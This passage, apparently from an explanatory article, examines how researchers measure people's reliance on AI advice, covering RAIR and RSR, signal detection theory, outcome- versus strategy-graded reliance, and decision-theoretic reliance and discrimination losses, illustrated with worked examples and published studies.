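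Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios because RAIR and RSR are conditional rates, calculated from only some of the cases. They argue that conditional rates are harder to interpret and usually have wider margins of error. The first point is debatable, since "she kept six right answers out of ten" is easier to understand than an odds ratio of 0.65. The second is weaker than it looks, because although the ratio uses all the cases, nearly all its information comes from the ten in which the user was initially right and the AI was wrong. If she made another 70 decisions in which she and the AI agreed, her automation bias would change only from 0.65 to 0.66.

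Other measures in their framework do add information. *Dominance strength* is the share of recommendations after which the person changed their answer. *Dominance orientation* is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. The user changed 16 answers in 100 cases, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, so her dominance strength is 0.16 and her dominance orientation is 0.5. Campagner and colleagues also count a change in confidence as influence. If the AI agrees with someone's wrong answer and makes them surer of it, a researcher who records confidence can detect this effect, which RAIR and RSR don't capture.

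They applied the framework to four sets of medical decisions, with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions in total. The clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, depending on the field. But in the MRI study, self-anchoring bias was 6.94, so the odds of wrongly keeping a first answer were about seven times the odds of rightly giving one up. RAIR would have shown this, but an agreement rate couldn't have.

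### Reading RAIR and RSR together

Anyone can get a perfect RAIR by always following the AI, or a perfect RSR by never following it, so neither rate means much alone. Yet Raees and Papangelis counted ten experiments that report RAIR and nine that report RSR, so at least one reports RAIR without RSR. The table compares the user in the example with four others who face the same hundred cases and give the same first answers. Two of these four are the users already described who also make 16 switches.

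| User | Over-reliance rate (correctness only) | Under-reliance rate (correctness only) | RAIR | RSR | Correct final answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user in the example | 70% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 78 |
| Makes all 16 switches where only the AI is right | 50% | 5% | 80% | 100% | 86 |
| Makes 6 switches where only the AI is right and 10 where only she is right | 100% | 17.5% | 30% | 0% | 66 |
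| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Never follows the AI | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 70 |

RAIR and RSR separate the three users who make 16 switches, which the agreement and switch fractions couldn't do, but they don't show who gets the most answers right. The user who always follows the AI has an RSR of zero but finishes with two more right answers than the user in the example. Only the AI is right in 20 cases and only the user is right in ten, so a percentage point of RAIR adds twice as many right answers as a percentage point of RSR. With a weaker AI, a point of RSR could add more. A researcher who reports the two rates should therefore also report the number of cases behind each.

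Schemmer and colleagues used both rates to test whether explanations help people judge AI advice. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 199. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews, decided whether each was genuine or fake, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Half the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw highlights on the words in the review that had most influenced it, showing the direction and size of each word's effect. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision and received no feedback after two practice reviews.

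| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Correct before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR did not change significantly. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance, and that participants weren't accepting more advice regardless of whether it was correct, because that would have lowered RSR.

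This conclusion is plausible but not secure. If participants had simply become more willing to switch, RSR should have fallen by about nine points, as much as RAIR rose. The measured fall was 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the data can't quite exclude a fall of nine. Accuracy after advice didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the improvement from first to final answer did, partly because the group with explanations started lower.

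The RSR of 72% in the group without explanations seems to have been high mainly because people rarely switched answers, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, someone who doesn't keep their right answer must have switched to the AI's wrong one, so this group switched in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. They switched in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, so they were almost as willing to accept bad advice as good advice. With explanations, the figures were 31% and 39%, a modest improvement.

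Trust had a similar effect to a general willingness to switch. Participants who trusted the AI more had higher RAIR and lower RSR, meaning they corrected more of their own errors but also accepted more of the AI's errors. Explanations had no measurable effect on trust.

### The cost of asking for a first answer

The two-step design can make people less willing to follow advice, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the low RAIR in the hotel experiment. Participants may have anchored on their first answers, giving them too much weight. An RSR from a two-step experiment may be too high for the same reason. This problem affects comparisons between groups that follow the same procedure, such as those with and without explanations, less than it affects claims about how much people rely on AI in general.

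In many workplaces, people don't give a first answer that could be recorded. If a program marks suspicious areas on a scan before the radiologist opens it, nobody knows what the radiologist would have concluded alone, and asking for an unaided reading every time would cancel out much of the time saved. Schemmer and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an approximation of real behaviour. They suggest collecting answers from people who work without AI and using those answers to build a model that predicts what someone's first answer would have been.

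Suppose a group of people similar to the user in the example answered her 100 cases without AI and, on average, got 10 of the 20 cases where the AI's advice was wrong incorrect. A researcher could then estimate that about 10 of her 14 errors in those cases weren't due to the AI. This would work reasonably well for an average across many users but would be less reliable for a single user, whose errors may differ from the group's.

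Most of the evidence comes from settings far from this kind of work. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 used a two-step design, 20 had lay participants (mostly crowd workers), and seven simulated the AI. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so lay participants have little basis for judging whether the AI is right on that task. A low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than how they would rely on AI in their own jobs.

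### Too few cases, and unusual ones

The more accurate the person or the AI, the fewer cases can be used to calculate the rates. Suppose a specialist is right in 95% of cases and an AI in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. In a hundred cases, there will be about four or five where only the AI is right and nine or ten where only the specialist is. Changing one decision could shift the specialist's RAIR by more than 20 percentage points.

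Short experiments with lay participants can have the same problem. He and colleagues gave participants logic questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two questions in each batch, so a participant's RSR within a batch could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, or undefined if their initial answers to both of those questions were wrong. A participant who answers 60% of questions correctly without advice would have an undefined RSR in about one batch in six.

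Researchers can get more usable cases by showing participants more of the AI's errors. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. On those reviews, the AI did no better than chance and slightly worse than the participants, so their reluctance to follow it was not obviously a mistake.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the same method to study *class imbalance*, which occurs when some categories are much more common than others in an AI's training data. They asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used two AI models, in random order. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue.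 For each model, they selected 30 correct predictions and 30 incorrect ones, so that both appeared equally accurate. They needed all 120 cases because only half of the eight combinations count towards RAIR and RSR.

With the balanced model, RAIR averaged 55% and RSR averaged 58%. With the unbalanced model, RAIR fell to 12% and RSR rose to 75%. Twenty participants scored above chance on both measures with the balanced model, and none did with the unbalanced one. The models' visible accuracy alone gave no reason to expect such a difference.

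According to von Felten and colleagues, participants may have noticed that the unbalanced model made systematic errors and then stopped relying on it even when it was right. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, whereas dengue was over-represented in the cases for the unbalanced model. Anyone who believed the instructions had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of dengue, but rejecting it lowered their RAIR whenever it was correct and their own diagnosis was wrong. A low RAIR can therefore depend on which cases the AI gets right, as well as on how carefully people judge its advice.

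The participants' first answers also changed during the experiment, probably because they had begun to learn each model's tendencies. Before seeing the advice for a patient, they became more likely to choose dengue with the unbalanced model and less likely to with the balanced one. RAIR and RSR treat the first answer as what someone would have decided without the AI, which is no longer true once earlier advice has shaped it. If someone has learned to give the AI's answer before seeing it, both measures leave the case out because the two answers match.

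## Separating the ability to spot errors from the readiness to accept advice

When someone becomes more willing to switch to an AI's answers, her RAIR rises and her RSR falls, even if she gets no better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separately measures how well a person can tell two situations apart and how readily she gives one answer rather than the other. Human factors researchers first used the theory to study people working with alarms, and researchers have more recently applied it to AI advice.

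### Evidence and cutoffs

Suppose a technician listens to engines for a faint knock that indicates a fault. The theory treats what she hears each time as a single quantity, the strength of the evidence for a fault. Faulty engines (the *signal*) usually produce stronger evidence than healthy ones (the *noise*), but the two ranges overlap, so she will sometimes be wrong. She reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff she has chosen. Reporting a real fault is a *hit*, overlooking one is a *miss*, and reporting a fault in a healthy engine is a *false alarm*. Lowering the cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms.

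The standard version assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of engine, and that the two curves are equally wide. Her *discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Her *response bias*, c, is the distance of her cutoff from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that she reports faults readily, and a positive c that she is reluctant to. Both can be calculated from her hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F):

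**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2**

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A technician who catches 84% of faults and raises false alarms on 16% of healthy engines has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who catches 98% of faults but raises false alarms on half the healthy engines also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. The two distinguish faulty engines from healthy ones about equally well, but the colleague needs less evidence before reporting a fault.

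Which of them has the better cutoff depends on how common faults are and on what each mistake costs:

**Best c = ln[(probability of noise ÷ probability of signal) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′**

The quantity in square brackets is how many times more likely the evidence must be with a fault than without one to justify reporting a fault. If healthy engines outnumber faulty ones nine to one, but a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel out and the best cutoff is neutral. When they don't cancel, a technician with a low d′ should move her cutoff further from neutral than one with a high d′, because weak evidence should rarely outweigh what she knows about how common faults are and how bad each kind of error is.

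### One cutoff for an alarm, another for silence

An imperfect alarm changes how likely a hazard is, so the person monitoring it should change her cutoff too. Robinson and Sorkin's *contingent criterion model* of 1985 describes an operator who uses a lower cutoff when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it is silent. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an example in which the operator and the alarm each have a d′ of 1 and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. With a hazard present half the time, the best cutoffs and the resulting rates are:

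| Situation | Probability of a hazard | Best c | Hazards reported | False alarms by the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm system | 50% | −0.69 | 88% | 58% |
| Alarm sounds | 65% | −1.32 | 97% | 79% |
| Alarm is silent | 27% | 0.31 | 57% | 21% |

Even when the alarm is silent, this operator should still report a hazard if her own evidence is strong enough.

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an alarm and its operator as one detection system. They showed that the setting designers usually choose, which gives the alarm itself the best hit and false alarm rates, is not the best for the two together. They recommend taking the operator's workload into account and argue that this can produce large gains.

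*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) proposes that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. *Compliance* is acting as though there is a hazard when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is acting as though there is none when it is silent. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one. On the *Royal Majesty*, the alarm that compared two position estimates never sounded, so the officers could not comply with it, but they could still rely on its silence.

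False alarms might be expected to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance on silence, but the two aren't fully separate. Dixon and colleagues found in 2007 that an alarm prone to false alarms reduced both, while one prone to misses reduced only reliance on silence. (This is how Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, summarise the result, although they use the two terms the other way round.)

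Zuniga and colleagues gave 60 students one of four alarms with the same d′ of 2.32. The alarms ranged from one that missed 9% of events and gave a false alarm in 15% of the other cases to one that missed 33% and gave false alarms in only 3%. The students responded to about 97% of alarms overall, and neither this rate nor the number of unprompted checks differed significantly between the four groups. Checking had little downside for the students and nobody told them about the misses, so they had little reason to treat the alarms differently.

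### Cutoffs that move too little

People generally move their cutoffs in the right direction, but not far enough. Researchers call this *sluggish beta*, after the symbol for the quantity in square brackets in the formula above. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from visual inspection, dental imaging and military target detection.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much an aid's advice changed people's judgements in three experiments with 113 people, mostly young adults. Participants judged whether images made of coloured dots were mainly orange or mainly blue, with and without an aid that they knew to be right 93% of the time. The aid's answer changed how much evidence they needed before saying "orange", but only by about half as much as it should have. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid,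 so they would have done better to copy its answers. Rewarding them with points didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing them how strong the aid's evidence was.

When people's cutoffs seem to shift too little on average, they may be using a mixture of strategies. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared several models with people's decisions. In the model that fit best, people sometimes adjust their cutoff too little and at other times defer to the aid. Training people to move their cutoffs further would address only the first habit.

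Under-using an aid matters more as the aid improves. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) found that people came close to the best possible performance with an aid that was right 60% of the time, because they had little to gain from it, but fell well short with aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time. The shortfall was even larger in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), which used a more realistic task than sorting dots.

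An increase in false alarms isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students search radar images for targets with an aid that stated its confidence. With clear images, the students raised false alarms in 26% of target-free cases when the aid was 25% confident and in 63% when it was 75% confident. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias. But the aid's confidence was accurate, since targets were present in 25% of cases when it was 25% confident and in 75% when it was 75% confident. Judging by their average results, the students were so poor at telling whether a target was present that, if misses and false alarms were equally bad, they should have reported targets more often when the aid was 75% confident, which would have produced even more false alarms.

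### Treating correct advice as the signal

The newer approach applies the same theory to the advice itself. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats an AI's error as the signal, because the overseer's task is to detect errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory to ten datasets, instead treats correct advice as the signal, so a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. The choice doesn't affect d′, but it changes the sign of c. The calculations below follow *Beyond AI advice*, in which a negative c means that someone accepts advice readily.

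Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree, as RAIR and RSR do. The hundred-case example has 30 of these. The user accepts 12 of the 20 correct recommendations, so H is 0.6, and 4 of the 10 incorrect ones, so F is 0.4. H equals her RAIR, and F equals 1 minus her RSR.

d′ = 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51

c = −[0.253 + (−0.253)] ÷ 2 = 0

She can tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent, and has no general tendency to accept or reject advice. If the calculation included the 70 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start, H would be 0.9 and F would be 0.7, giving a d′ of 0.76 and a c of −0.90. She would then seem better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and strongly inclined to accept it, mainly because she often reaches the AI's answer on her own.

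A neutral cutoff isn't her best choice because, when she and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right twice as often as she is. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her best c is ln(0.5) ÷ 0.51, or about −1.37. She would then accept about 95% of the correct recommendations and 87% of the incorrect ones, and finish with about 80.3 correct answers out of 100 instead of 78. Always following the AI would give her 80, so her ability to judge its advice adds only about 0.3 correct answers per 100.

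The table shows what she could achieve with better discrimination.

| d′ | Correct answers with a neutral cutoff | Best c | Correct answers with the best cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.0 | Always accept | 80.0 |
| 0.51 (the user in the example) | 78.0 | −1.37 | 80.3 |
| 1 | 80.7 | −0.69 | 81.9 |
| 2 | 85.2 | −0.35 | 85.7 |

Moving her cutoff would gain her 2.3 answers, while raising her d′ to 2 would gain her more than seven, even if she kept a neutral cutoff. Better discrimination also makes the exact cutoff less important. Decision-theoretic accounts similarly separate reliance loss from discrimination loss.

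The best cutoff depends on the AI's accuracy when the two disagree, which here is 67%, not on its overall accuracy of 80%. If the user applied the overall figure, she would set her cutoff at −2.7 and accept nearly everything. The relative harm of the two kinds of error matters just as much. If accepting wrong advice is twice as bad as rejecting correct advice, that offsets the two-to-one odds that the AI is right, and her neutral cutoff is best. If it is three times as bad, her best c is 0.80, and she has been accepting advice too readily.

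She could also use different cutoffs for different kinds of case, as the operator does for alarms and silence. When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 16 of 18 typical cases but only 4 of 12 unusual ones. If her d′ is 0.51 for each kind, she should accept essentially all the advice in typical cases and use a c of 1.37 in unusual ones, which would give her about 84 correct answers. Almost all of this gain comes from recognising the kind of case, since judging individual recommendations adds only about 0.1 of a correct answer.

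### Interfaces that change only the cutoff

Researchers can check whether a new interface helps people judge advice or just makes them accept more of it by measuring how often they follow correct advice and override incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases. With the simplest interface, participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and overrode 43.8% of incorrect advice. With the richest, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. Overall, they responded correctly to the advice in 67% of cases, up from 62%, so the richer interface looks better.

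When those rates are converted, d′ rises from 0.31 with the simplest interface to 0.38 with the richest, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting more advice from an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made the results worse. The rates also include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway, so the d′ values partly reflect their skill at the task.

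In the hotel review experiment, by contrast, both d′ and c changed a little. Converted from the experiment's RAIR and RSR, d′ rose from 0.04 without explanations to 0.23 with them, and c fell from 0.56 to 0.40.

A change in cutoff isn't necessarily harmful. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. A hit meant detecting a theme, as in the older approach. Participants who received AI recommendations had a lower c than the control group, by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the interface, with no significant difference in d′ or overall accuracy. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", but the baseline c was 1.16, so the recommendations moved people who were very cautious about reporting a theme slightly towards neutral. Whether that was harmful depends on how often the themes were present and how harmful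 each kind of mistake would be.

### When the assumptions fail

If correct and incorrect advice vary unequally in how convincing they seem, a person's calculated d′ can change just because she accepts advice more readily. For example, an AI's correct answers might all look fairly plausible, while its errors range from absurd to very persuasive. Suppose the evidence for correct advice has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for incorrect advice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Someone who accepts advice when the evidence is above 1 will have a calculated d′ of 0.5. If she lowers that threshold to −1, her calculated d′ rises to 1.5, although she is no better at judging advice. Researchers can check for this by asking people how confident they are, which shows how hits and false alarms change together at several thresholds.

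Small samples are a more common problem. With 20 correct and 10 incorrect recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for the user's d′ runs from about −0.5 to 1.5. A d′ of 1.5 would put her best cutoff at −0.46 instead of −1.37. Benk and Miller's participants made ten judgments in each of two phases, so individual estimates of d′ must have been very imprecise.

Rates of 0% or 100% need correcting because their z values are infinite. Bartlett and McCarley use a standard correction, which adds half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). With 100 trials per condition, this distorts the results little. But someone who accepted all the advice in the 30 disagreements would get a corrected d′ of 0.29, even though she did not distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

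Combining data from many people gives a larger sample but can underestimate their discrimination. If two people both have a d′ of 1, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of 1, the d′ calculated from their average rates is only 0.62. Berger and colleagues average acceptance rates within each dataset before calculating d′, so their estimates may be too low. One person's discrimination can also be underestimated if her cutoff changes during the experiment. In Benk and Miller's study, cutoffs fell between the training and test phases in two of the three groups that received recommendations.

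The standard calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, which that kind of drift violates. A user who has just seen the AI make a mistake may reject its next recommendation whatever its quality. Meyer and Kuchar further assume that, given the true state of the world, the person's information is unrelated to the aid's. Under that assumption, an operator and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can together reach about 1.3. The user in the example shares ten errors with the AI, whereas six would be expected if their errors were unrelated, so she would gain less from combining their judgments than calculations based on that assumption suggest.

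The theory also assumes that every recommendation is either signal or noise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) identify this division as the basis of the standard approach in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, and propose a version in which an item can belong partly to each category. A chatbot's summary with nine accurate points and one invented point would fit that version better.

An overseer may need to check more than accuracy. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the user is deciding whom to interview for a job, and four of the 12 accurate recommendations she accepted treated a candidate unfairly. If advice must be both accurate and fair to count as correct, she accepted 8 of 16 correct recommendations and 8 of 14 incorrect ones. Her d′ falls from 0.51 to −0.18, which would suggest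 that she was slightly more likely to accept incorrect advice than correct advice.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, shows how hard it can be to choose the standard. The law's requirement for human oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, which raises the question of whether an employer's overseer would be bound by the company's interpretation of fairness. A minimum selection rate also applies to a whole set of decisions, so the software can fail to meet it even if there is no single recommendation that the overseer should have rejected.

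## Judging reliance by what could be known at the time

A user deciding whether to follow an AI's advice doesn't yet know whether it is right, so grading her decision by the right answer rewards luck as well as judgment. Baron and Hershey (1988) argue more generally in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that information available only after a decision has no bearing on how good the decision was, because nobody could have used it to decide better.

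People find this standard hard to apply. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

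Baron and Hershey say outcomes can be indirectly relevant to judging a decision in two situations. If an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. And over a series of similar decisions, outcomes show the odds. Both situations arise with AI advice, since researchers rarely know everything a user noticed, and only past results can show how accurate an AI is. Someone who accepts the argument therefore still needs outcomes to estimate the odds, but shouldn't judge a choice by a single outcome.

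### Outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance

Fok and Weld (2023) apply this reasoning to AI advice in *In Search of Verifiability*, where they coin the terms *outcome-graded* and *strategy-graded* reliance. Under the strategy-graded definition, a person relies appropriately if they accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than them and reject it when they can expect the AI to do worse.

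They raise two objections to judging reliance by outcomes. One is that nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in. By this standard, a patient who chose the best doctor in the world but had an unlucky outcome chose inappropriately. The other is that identical cases can receive opposite verdicts. Suppose two loan applications have exactly the same details, the AI predicts that neither borrower will default, and one of them does. A loan officer who followed the AI both times would be judged to have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she could not have known which borrower would default.

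In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should follow it. In 100,000 cases, she would make about one error by always following the AI and about 40,000 by relying on herself. Yet an outcome-graded measure counts that one error as over-reliance, and if her first answer in that case was right, her RSR is 0%.

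The objection about timing matters less to a researcher than to a user, because researchers know the right answers by the time they calculate their scores. Luck also tends to average out when they compare two large groups on the same cases. The objection about identical cases is harder to answer, because no policy can separate two applications with the same details. A researcher therefore can't tell from the distance to a perfect score how much better anyone could have done.

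### What the expectation rests on

Strategy-graded reliance depends on an expectation, and Fok and Weld point out that people can form one from several kinds of information. With only the past record, people would follow whichever has been right more often, themselves or the AI, and could never do better than that one alone. They can do better by also considering the features of the case, as experienced photographers do when they let the camera set the exposure in most scenes but override it in snow. They can also use the advice itself, for example by accepting positive results from an AI that rarely gives false positives and checking its negative ones. They can use the AI's explanation too, but Fok and Weld argue that explanations seldom help unless they let people check the answer.

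Each kind of information leads to a different verdict in the hundred-case example. For the third row of the table, suppose the AI answers "yes" in five of the 12 unusual cases where it disagrees with the user, and is right in four of those five. It answers "no" in the other seven and is wrong every time.

| What the user knows | Best policy when she and the AI disagree | Share of disagreements in which to follow the AI | Correct final answers out of 100 |
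| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past record only | Always follow the AI | 1.00 | 80 |
| Past record for each kind of case | Follow it in typical cases | 0.60 | 84 |
| The same, and how the AI's accuracy varies with its answer | Follow it in typical cases, and in unusual cases when it says "yes" | 0.77 | 87 |
| The right answers | Follow it whenever it is right | 0.67 | 90 |

A user who followed the AI in 70% of disagreements would under-rely on it according to the first and third rows and over-rely on it according to the second and fourth. More information can raise or lower the appropriate level of reliance, so researchers can't assume that a rough benchmark errs on the safe side.

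Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show that people decided badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision, including how researchers would score their answers. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those met this standard in even one condition. By this standard, the first row is the fair one for the user in the example if nobody told her that the AI does worse on unusual cases and she never learned how her earlier decisions turned out. In that case, she should have followed the AI every time.

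Hullman and colleagues identify four ways people can fall short when they do have the information. The user might start with a wrong idea of the AI's accuracy, misread the case in front of her, revise her beliefs too much or too little, or believe the right things and still pick the wrong option. A low score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

A benchmark can also assume too much of people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation is worthless to a perfectly rational user who already has the features of the case and the AI's prediction. The software derives the explanation from those two things, so it adds no information. By the same reasoning, a perfectly rational user who has all the features the AI used doesn't need the prediction either. Real people do gain from predictions, because they can't extract all the information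 in an X-ray or a long document. A benchmark that assumes they can is a valid upper limit, but it may be far above what any person could achieve.

### How much to follow, and in which cases

The user in the example gets 78 answers right, and the AI alone gets 80. She would have done better by always following it, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But the correctness-only rates suggest the opposite, with over-reliance at 70% and under-reliance at 10%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same contradiction in published experiments. It resolves the contradiction by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

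Their *reliance level* equals the switch fraction, so the user's is 16 ÷ 30, or 0.53. They then compare her with a rational decision-maker who sees her first answer, the AI's advice and the case, and adopts whichever answer has the better expected score. Suppose all this decision-maker knows about the case is whether it is typical or unusual.

The *rational baseline* is the best score possible without looking at individual cases, so it comes from either always or never following the AI. Here it is 80, from always following the AI.

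The *rational benchmark* is the best expected score for someone who does look at them. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the 18 typical disagreements, where it is right 16 times, and keeps the user's first answer in the 12 unusual ones, where the AI is right only four times. This gives her 84 right answers, an attainable gain of four over the baseline.

The *appropriate reliance level* is the rational decision-maker's level, which is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60. The user's level is 0.53, so the user slightly under-relies on the AI.

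Guo and colleagues next calculate the best expected score for someone held to the user's reliance level. That person would follow the AI in 16 of the 18 typical disagreements and reject its answer in the other two, without knowing which two to choose. Each rejection replaces a 16-in-18 chance of being right with a 2-in-18 chance, which loses 0.78 correct answers on average. The benchmark at the user's reliance level is therefore about 82.4.

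This splits the gap between the benchmark and her score into two losses, both measured as shares of the attainable gain:

**Reliance loss** = (benchmark − benchmark at the user's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

**Discrimination loss** = (benchmark at the user's reliance level − user's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Her reliance loss is (84 − 82.4) ÷ 4, or 0.39, and her discrimination loss is (82.4 − 78) ÷ 4, or 1.11. They add up to more than 1 because she finished below the baseline. About three-quarters of her loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, so encouraging her to follow it more often would address only the smaller problem. She could address both with a simple rule, following the AI in typical disagreements and keeping her own answer in unusual ones. Her RAIR and RSR would then both rise from 60% to 80%.

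The table applies the same calculation to the other users from the earlier sections.

| User | Reliance level | Benchmark at that level | Correct final answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user in the example | 0.53 | 82.4 | 78 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| Makes all 16 switches where only the AI is right | 0.53 | 82.4 | 86 | 0.39 | −0.89 |
| Makes 6 switches where only the AI is right and 10 where only she is right | 0.53 | 82.4 | 66 | 0.39 | 4.11 |
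| Always follows the AI | 1.00 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 70 | 70 | 3.50 | 0 |

The last two users have no discrimination loss, even though neither discriminates between cases. They follow the AI in every disagreement or in none, which leaves no choice about which cases to follow it in, so their whole loss comes from their reliance level.

The user with 86 right answers scored above the benchmark that Guo and colleagues describe as an upper limit. The limit applies to the expected score of people who know no more than the rational decision-maker, so she either was lucky or noticed something besides the kind of case. A researcher who finds a negative discrimination loss should suspect that the benchmark leaves out information people were using.

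Measuring losses in correct answers, money or lives is better than comparing reliance levels alone, because people can rely on an AI to very different degrees without harm. If a user and an AI were equally accurate in every kind of case, she could expect the same score whether she followed it always, never or half the time. The scoring can also weight errors differently, so that a missed tumour counts for more than an unnecessary scan.

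### Blending two opinions instead of choosing between them

Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker has to adopt either the user's answer or the AI's. Both are wrong in ten cases, so even with perfect foresight she would get only 90 right. Someone who knows how confident the user and the AI each are can sometimes do better.

Combining two opinions properly requires knowing how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's probability at 40%. Both estimates are below 50%, so choosing between their answers gives "no" either way. But each has found evidence that raises the odds sixfold, from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 3. If their evidence is independent, together it raises the odds 36-fold, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. If they both noticed the same shadow on the same X-ray, the AI's estimate adds nothing and the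 probability stays at 40%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first version July 2023, latest August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether experts can do this. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated how likely each condition was, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a model from 2019, used only the X-ray.

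Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, counting a disease as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%.

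Agarwal and colleagues compared accuracy using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher estimate than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical blend of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. Combining the two could therefore improve accuracy, but when the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's and, on average, no closer to the experts' verdict. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their deviation from that verdict by 4%.

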